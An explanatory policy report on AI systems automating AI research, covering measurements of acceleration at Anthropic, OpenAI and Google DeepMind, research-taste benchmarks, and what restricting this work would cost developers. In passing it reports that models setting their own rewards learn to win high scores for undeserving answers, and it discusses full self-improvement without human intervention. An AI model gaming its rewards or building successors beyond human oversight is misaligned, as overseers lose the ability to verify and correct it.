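# Restricting automated AI research: its danger, its value to developers and the cost of forgoing it

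## What it means for AI to automate AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and judge results in AI research and development. A company that does this uses its current AI system to help build the next one. If the next system does the work better, it can help build a third, and so on. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

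Leading developers already automate part of their AI research. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 describes AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

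In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the newer term, recursive self-improvement (RSI). Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, whereas the current loop of AI helping to develop AI began with far weaker systems, which have taken over one task after another.

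Many researchers regard automating AI research as the most dangerous use of AI. It could produce dangerous abilities before anyone can test for them, and it gives people less influence over the design of each new system. The leading developers' plans still depend on it. The policy question is whether anyone can limit this use without developers losing their business or states losing their position.

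### From an idea to a finished model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. It is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network does something useful. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of people from frontier companies, government and universities. It divides the labour between research scientists, who think up hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments from crashing and collect the data. The work runs roughly from ideas through code, small experiments and data to two kinds of training, and then to testing. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in the job but does not sort them by training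 phase, because work such as writing experiment code turns up in every phase.

AI research starts with choosing what to try, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data, or another way of scoring answers. AI systems are weakest at this step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of the company's own Claude models. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 did so 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the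 models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. By spring 2026, then, Claude could often suggest a better step when a researcher had chosen badly, but this is a much smaller task than deciding what a laboratory should work on.

Researchers then have to turn an idea into software, and models write most of the code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Engineers direct and review the work. Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, though by mid-2026 many considered it roughly as good as human code.

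Developers try ideas on small models first because a full training run is too expensive to risk on an untested idea. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. As Anthropic says, the size of the speedup means little by itself because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison with a person on the same task is more informative.

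In that test the goal is set in advance. Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, seems to work in a similar way. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems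 running the experiments that people direct.

AI systems also clean and generate training data. They filter out poor text at a scale no human staff could match, and they expand small sets of curated examples into large ones. Developers can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

In pretraining, the first of the two kinds of training, the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. This takes an enormous amount of compute, or computing power, usually counted in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Agents cannot do this learning for the network, but they can make the arithmetic more efficient, for instance by tuning kernels, the short programs that tell a chip how to perform operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* lists kernels among the tasks well suited to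 automation, because the results come back fast and are easy to check. Agents can also help keep training systems running. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks in simulated settings, called environments, each with some way of scoring the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier company said they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than one person could have made by hand. Models also score many of the attempts.

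Last, the developer tests what the model can do and how it behaves. AI systems also help with this step by looking for weaknesses, writing new test cases and grading the answers. Testing limits all the other steps, because an automated loop can improve only what can be reliably scored. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that models trained on their own output improve where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and improve less elsewhere. Models that set their own rewards tend to learn how to get high scores for answers that don't deserve them.

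Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before any release. Toner and colleagues report that researchers often start using new models before release. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher jumped in late July 2026, and guesses that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover the part of the loop that happens before it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

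### A matter of degree

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean different things. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that some leading companies apply the term whenever AI contributes to better models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. Two companies in the same position could therefore disagree about whether they have reached RSI. It is clearer to define RSI as the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then help build the next, and to treat it as a spectrum. Full RSI is the extreme case, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

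The weakest forms of automation cover jobs that hardly anyone finds alarming, such as filtering data or tuning a kernel. Google already uses AI to lay out parts of the chips that run its models. In a stronger form, an agent takes a researcher's one-line request and returns a finished experiment. Epoch AI's list rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, a person leads most of the work. At 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement.

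In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development, using almost the same wording as Epoch's level 4. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the month as August and adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research. The 26% figure doesn't show whether Claude leads the harder or easier parts of the work.

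Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) had not arrived by August 2026. People still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) goes further and rejects the label "recursive self-improvement" altogether. Pickering grants that AI generates data, writes code and grades outputs, but argues that this is only AI-assisted development because people still choose the objectives and curate the data from outside the model. Toner and colleagues mention other observers who see AI tools in human-driven work as mundane, comparable to the arrival of modern programming languages or digital spreadsheets.

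Pickering is right about who is in charge, but that settles less about speed than it seems to. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good judgment about what to research, progress could still compound, because people would spend their time setting direction, which is a small fraction of the work, and each of them would steer far more of the rest. But under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up come to limit the whole. Anthropic has already met this limit, with human review of code becoming a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. An intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research, might therefore begin well before full automation, as Epoch AI notes, or might stall on the work people still have to do. Measurements of how much AI has already sped up AI development are disputed.

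### A program that rewrites itself, and a company that does not stop

The phrase "self-improvement" suggests a program that edits its own code, and such programs exist. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes models that revise their own drafts, models that train on data they have generated, and agents that rewrite their own harness (the instructions, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent). Nearly all of this is what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which the system improves against a fixed outside standard and a person audits the outcome. Without an outside standard, the results are poor. The survey cites an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning unaided, and sometimes make it worse.

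Today's debate is mainly about AI systems that help to build their successors. Claude helps to build the next Claude by writing code and running experiments for a company, not by changing its own weights. The company trains a different network, and its staff then use that network to work on the one after. The gains build up from one system to the next rather than within a single program. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is; here the best answer is the developer, with its staff, data centres and budget.

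Automated AI research is easier to restrict when a company runs it than it would be if a program were rewriting itself on a private computer, where there would be few points of control. A company decides which models its researchers may use, for which projects and with how much compute, and a rule could address each of those decisions. However, outsiders know about these decisions mostly from what companies choose to publish.

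### Why limits and business collide

Proposed limits mostly target capabilities research, which is meant to make models more capable. They tend to exempt safety research, which is meant to make models reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, and ideally they would not affect customers. But capabilities research, safety research and customers' work all draw on the same skill. The agents that studied how a weak model might supervise a strong one, which is safety research, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and compared scores, just as they would have done to make a model more powerful.

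Commercial software work also overlaps closely with AI research. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, a model gets a real codebase and bug report and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to the top of the scale in two years. Any business with software wants the ability to fix bugs this way, and the same ability applies to the code used to train models. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and its own infrastructure and security teams use it to navigate the company's systems and diagnose faults. If a developer removed the skill that speeds up AI research, it would also remove much of what its customers pay for. To preserve the business, a limit has to apply to what people do with a model, and someone then has to distinguish AI research from other coding.

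Even companies that favour restraint have a financial incentive to keep developing AI. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that it expected to slow down itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) observed that the company was then worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public. Salvaggio reports that by November it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's stated reason for not stopping alone, which applies to states as much as to firms, is that whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

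## How much AI now speeds up AI development

The danger of automating AI research and what developers would lose by giving it up both depend on how much it speeds up AI progress. Published figures vary widely. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were each merging eight times as much code as in 2024. An outside evaluator estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

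Much of this spread arises because the figures measure different things. Lines of code measure activity. A task success rate measures how often an agent finishes a job that someone chose to give it. The speed of progress, meaning how quickly models become more capable, also depends on whether the finished jobs were worth doing and how much compute is available to test ideas.

### Code, and hours of agent work

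The code figures come from Anthropic's own records, published in June 2026. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so the added reliability was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

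The share of code that AI writes, which had passed 80% at Anthropic, is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up development. If a researcher spent a quarter of the week writing code, a model that wrote all of it instantly would make that researcher only a third faster.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on regardless, which excludes the extra jobs that inflate the code count. The answers still depend on guesses about a world without AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, similarly found a survey in an earlier Anthropic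 risk report to be weak evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, offers a strict definition. AI gives a fourfold acceleration if the company would be equally happy with no AI and employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were giving that much acceleration. A researcher could truthfully report four times the output and still fall well short of this standard, for instance if the extra output consisted of less valuable experiments.

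OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time and doesn't mean research goes three times faster. The total includes time agents spend on failed experiments.

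Among OpenAI researchers who run experiments, the average number per person also reached a record in August. This is a better measure of research output than running time, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than any of these measures.

### How often agents finish the job

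Task success is a better measure than volume because it leaves out work that failed. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude graded the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic warns that monthly changes in the mix of tasks can move the rate in the short term.

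OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, breaks down results by length and type of task. In October, agents finished without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls the second group complex inference coding (inference is the running of a finished model). Agents needed more help on longer tasks. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

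These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. If researchers assign harder work as agents improve, the rate can stay flat despite the improvement. The rate can also rise because researchers have learned which tasks to avoid assigning. When an agent succeeds 46% of the time, someone also has to check which attempts succeeded.

The gap between 79% and 25% matters more for overall speed than the average does. Suppose a team spends half its hours monitoring training runs and half writing serving code, and agents take over 79% of the first job and 25% of the second without taking up any human time. People still work 48% of the original hours, so the team goes about twice as fast. More than three quarters of their remaining time goes to serving code. If the agents then took over all the monitoring, the team would reach only about 2.7 times its original speed, because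 the serving code would still limit it (Amdahl's law).

### Choosing which experiments to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can decide which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste. Neither code nor task success shows whether a model has this skill. The test has eight new research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. The coding agent is the same in every run, so a model can't score well by programming better. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip.

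Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to attempt the same problems with the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each problem, and the models were compared with the best attempt. The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is two if the model needs half as many chip-hours as the expert to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but by an uncertain margin.

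The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but the quality of their final results has kept doubling every 14.6 months, as it did before December 2025.

TasteVal also covers only part of what researchers mean by taste. It gave the models a fixed problem with a clear score and quick feedback, whereas a laboratory has to choose its problems and may wait weeks for the results of a large experiment. Anthropic's test of next steps in real work sessions came closer to daily research, but another model judged the suggestions and nobody carried them out. TasteVal provides stronger evidence on its narrower question because it ran the experiments.

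### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers need compute to find out whether their ideas work. If AI helps them produce four times as many ideas and the number of chips stays the same, most of the new ideas wait in a queue. Greenblatt proposed a simple model of this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses as well:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

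Software progress is the rate at which a developer finds better methods. Labour includes work by both people and AI. Research compute is what the developer uses for experiments, as distinct from the training compute that goes into the final model. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling only one increases it by less.

| Labour | Research compute | Software progress |
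|---|---|---|
| 4 times | unchanged | 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.1 × 2^0.45, or about 2.9 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | unchanged | 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times |
| unchanged | 2 times | 2^0.45, or about 1.4 times |

The exponents and the form of the equation are both assumptions. The equation implies that extra labour always helps at least a little. If labour is a worse substitute for experiments than the equation assumes, gains from labour alone would run out sooner. In the same model, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, as in the TasteVal result, is like having 2.3 times the research compute. That would make progress about 1.5 times as fast if a laboratory's real problems resembled the test.

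If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the pace at which models improve requires much more than doubling the productivity of the people who build them, because software is only one source of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster software progress would have to be. If better software and more training compute used to contribute equally, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast.

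### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR tried to measure the pace of improvement itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked over eleven weeks from August to October, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

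The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration would be measurement error. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It applies only to well-specified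 tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the estimate carries over to messier work.

Unreleased models affect the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. A single jump might come from one lucky discovery. With the newer internal models included, scores keep climbing quickly after the jump, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

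METR's staff had not expected this much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evaluators' expectations are therefore less likely to have biased the result. Anthropic's private estimates also supported the finding. In its public risk report that August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

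Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this factor of two. The company crosses it when progress reaches twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI research automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

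Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. It adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so the full version would probably not settle every question either.

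### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Models could improve faster for reasons unrelated to automation, such as more chips, more staff or a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and says that other causes probably played a part in late 2025. This claim is much weaker than the 1.9-fold estimate. METR calls it substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cites no decisive evidence for it. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted the reasons.

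Tadepalli argues that AI's own share is below half. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but Anthropic may also have used much more compute for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip-hour of experiments becomes more valuable. A company that can buy compute at a steady price should then buy more until its research compute has grown by the same factor as labour. If AI multiplies labour by K, research compute also grows by a factor of K, and progress grows by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On this account, AI labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

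The argument infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, but a company can't always get chips when it wants them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, gives Tadepalli's response. Additional research compute must come from new purchases or from chips that now train models and serve customers, so each further chip-hour may cost more than the last. But to return AI's share to 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. The share would also recover if labour mattered far more than compute, with exponents of roughly 0.9 and 0.1. Tadepalli finds that implausible because AI companies spend more on research compute than on research staff. METR's interviews also give the argument some direct support, since one researcher described being held up only by ideas and compute,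 no longer by code.

The two sides may disagree more about how to assign credit than about what happened. Suppose K is two. Without AI, Anthropic would have had little reason to buy the additional research compute, and progress would return to its old rate, so in that sense AI caused all of the doubling. If Anthropic kept the AI but had to hold research compute at its old level, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times the old rate. Tadepalli allows that METR may have credited AI with the compute that AI made worthwhile. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for slowing the process down, because it shows that limiting research compute would slow progress even if the models stayed in use.

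The assumption about research compute also changes the estimate of how productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. Cotra assumes that research compute stayed on its previous trend and that labour and compute matter equally. Labour then has to grow by the square of the speed-up in software, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. If research compute grew along with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, two to three times the labour would have been enough initially. The staff's reports are therefore weaker confirmation of Cotra's estimate than they appear, particularly since such self-reports tend to be too high.

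### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

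Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. Both statements could also be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a developer needs more and more research labour to keep its old pace, and AI may be supplying it. Google DeepMind's progress would then be no faster than last year's, but it would be much slower without AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a comparison with past rates, whereas Anthropic's staff compared the present with a world without AI, so their answers could differ even if both were right.

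### How the figures fit together

Under the model, an eightfold rise in code, a fourfold rise in output per researcher and a twofold rise in the pace of progress could all be true of Anthropic at once. If AI made its researchers four times as productive, as the March poll suggests, and research compute doubled relative to its earlier trend, software progress would be about 2.9 times as fast. If software used to account for between half and two thirds of all progress, models would then improve 2.0 to 2.3 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate.

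If AI only doubled researchers' productivity and research compute stayed on trend, models would improve 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That is below the confidence interval for METR's main measurement but near the bottom of the range METR considers possible. So Anthropic's progress has probably sped up substantially, probably with AI as a major reason, but the speed-up could be anywhere from slight to threefold. The evidence for other developers is thinner. OpenAI's agents have clearly become more useful, but its task figures cannot be converted into a rate of progress, and Google DeepMind's index showed no acceleration as of October.

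All this concerns a speed-up that has already happened, not whether the feedback can keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though Anthropic redacted much of that analysis as well. Tests of public models are unlikely to fill the gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The most useful missing figure is how much compute Anthropic has used for experiments in each month since October 2025, which it must already know.

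## What research automation is worth to a developer, and what giving it up alone would cost

A developer's internal research, such as the experiments Claude runs at Anthropic, earns no money until it leads to models that do more, cost less to run or reach the market before a rival's. A developer that gave up automated research would therefore keep its present income at first but lose part of the income it expects. The size of the loss would depend mainly on whether its rivals gave it up too.

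### How faster research pays

A developer can improve its models by training them with more compute or by finding better methods, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Public estimates had typically been higher. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted that the count includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that the largest models could still have used more. Even so, Anthropic probably owes its position more to its methods, and less to the size of its training runs, than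 outsiders had assumed.

Finding methods takes compute too, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The best models' results on TasteVal suggest that automation can get more research out of the same compute.

Better methods also make models cheaper to run. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's October IPO filing by the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网, puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 160% in 2025. Revenue in that half-year was $16.3 billion, so these costs came to about $7.8 billion. A method that cut them by a tenth would have saved nearly $800 million, about half of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the period.

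Developers are spending heavily on AI for their own researchers. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Running its own models costs OpenAI less, but if chips are short and customers are waiting, the list price is roughly the income it gives up by letting a researcher use the capacity. The company evidently expects the research to be worth more than that, but the return depends on future models, and outsiders can't yet tell whether the spending has paid off.

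Research can increase a developer's sales by putting its models ahead of its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and then by about 47% in the third, to roughly $17 billion, according to the CNBC figures that Tsai quotes in *Anthropic S-1* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to a period of weaker model quality, when people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Seasonal demand may also have mattered, and no company can keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter. Usage charges made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and a customer who pays by usage can move work to a better model and stop paying for the old one almost at once.

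Yet in that disappointing third quarter Anthropic added more revenue than it had earned in all of 2025. The market was growing so fast that a company could lose ground to its rivals and still sell far more than before. A few months of weaker models seem to have reduced Anthropic's growth without shrinking its existing business.

Sales and the prospect of more sales bring in capital, which pays for chips and staff. Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest offering on record raised $81 billion. At that price, investors are buying a share of future models.

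### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its task success rates for October show that the intern still needs a good deal of help.

As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-offering document, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get there. Mowshowitz also concludes from the document that Anthropic will not pace development on its own. The company would accept outside evaluators by itself, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did.

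Both conclusions are a critic's paraphrase of a very long legal document. Companies selling shares must also list whatever might hurt the investment, so a warning about losing to rivals is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. Anthropic lists the danger of moving too fast as well. 虎嗅网 counts recursive self-improvement among the safety risks in the filing, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports a warning that models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could damage the business. If these warnings are right, investors could lose money whether Anthropic automates research too slowly or too fast.

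Anthropic's directors have some legal room to choose the slower course. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Outside shareholders who wanted faster progress therefore could not force it by voting, though they could sell their shares.

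### Selling agents and using them for research

A rule could limit a developer's own use of coding agents for capabilities research without restricting sales to customers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) draft a definition for such a rule. Under their definition, the limit would apply to compute used to make models more capable, but not to customers' access to models or to narrow kinds of product development and safety work. They want outside access to continue partly because it spreads power, and knowledge of what the models can do, beyond the companies.

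In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. A developer would therefore lose some product work that had little to do with the next model. That loss is probably modest compared with the revenue the developer would keep under their definition.

A developer would keep nearly all of its revenue on the day a rule restricting automated AI research took effect, because it could still sell the same models. It might also have more chips to run them on. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a developer that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under the paper's illustrative limit, the share for capabilities research falls to 19% and the share for customers rises to 51%.

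The developer in this example could serve customers with about 2.7 times as much compute. Selling all of it would require lower prices, but total revenue would fall only if the price dropped by more than 63%. This assumes that chips used for research can also run models for customers, and that customers want to use existing models that much more. Where demand exceeds supply, a limit on research could raise revenue for a while.

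Growth is harder to estimate. 虎嗅网 puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some had found more uses for AI, which a limit on research would not stop. Others spent more because newer models could do jobs that older ones could not, and that growth would slow. The published accounts do not show how much of the increase came from each.

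Restricting internal research could be fairly cheap for a developer whose competitors accept the same limit, but very expensive for one that accepts it alone. If the limit covered every developer, the whole industry would grow more slowly than planned, but each company could keep its customers because they would have no better model to switch to. A developer limited alone would eventually lose sales as its models aged and its rivals' models improved.

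### If one developer stops alone

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A simple calculation shows how long such a lead would last. Suppose a developer's nearest rival needs L months to reach the point where the developer is now. If the developer then advances at a fraction f of the rival's pace, the rival catches up after

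L / (1 − f) months.

A developer with a three-month lead that stopped completely would be level with its rival after three months. If it gave up only automation, it would lose the lead more slowly. If automation has doubled the pace of progress at both companies, the developer would fall to half its rival's pace and the lead would last six months. If automation has made progress only 1.3 times as fast, the lead would last about 13 months. METR's assessment of Anthropic is consistent with either speedup. AI may account for only part of the acceleration, in which case the lead would last longer. It would run out sooner if the rival kept speeding up.

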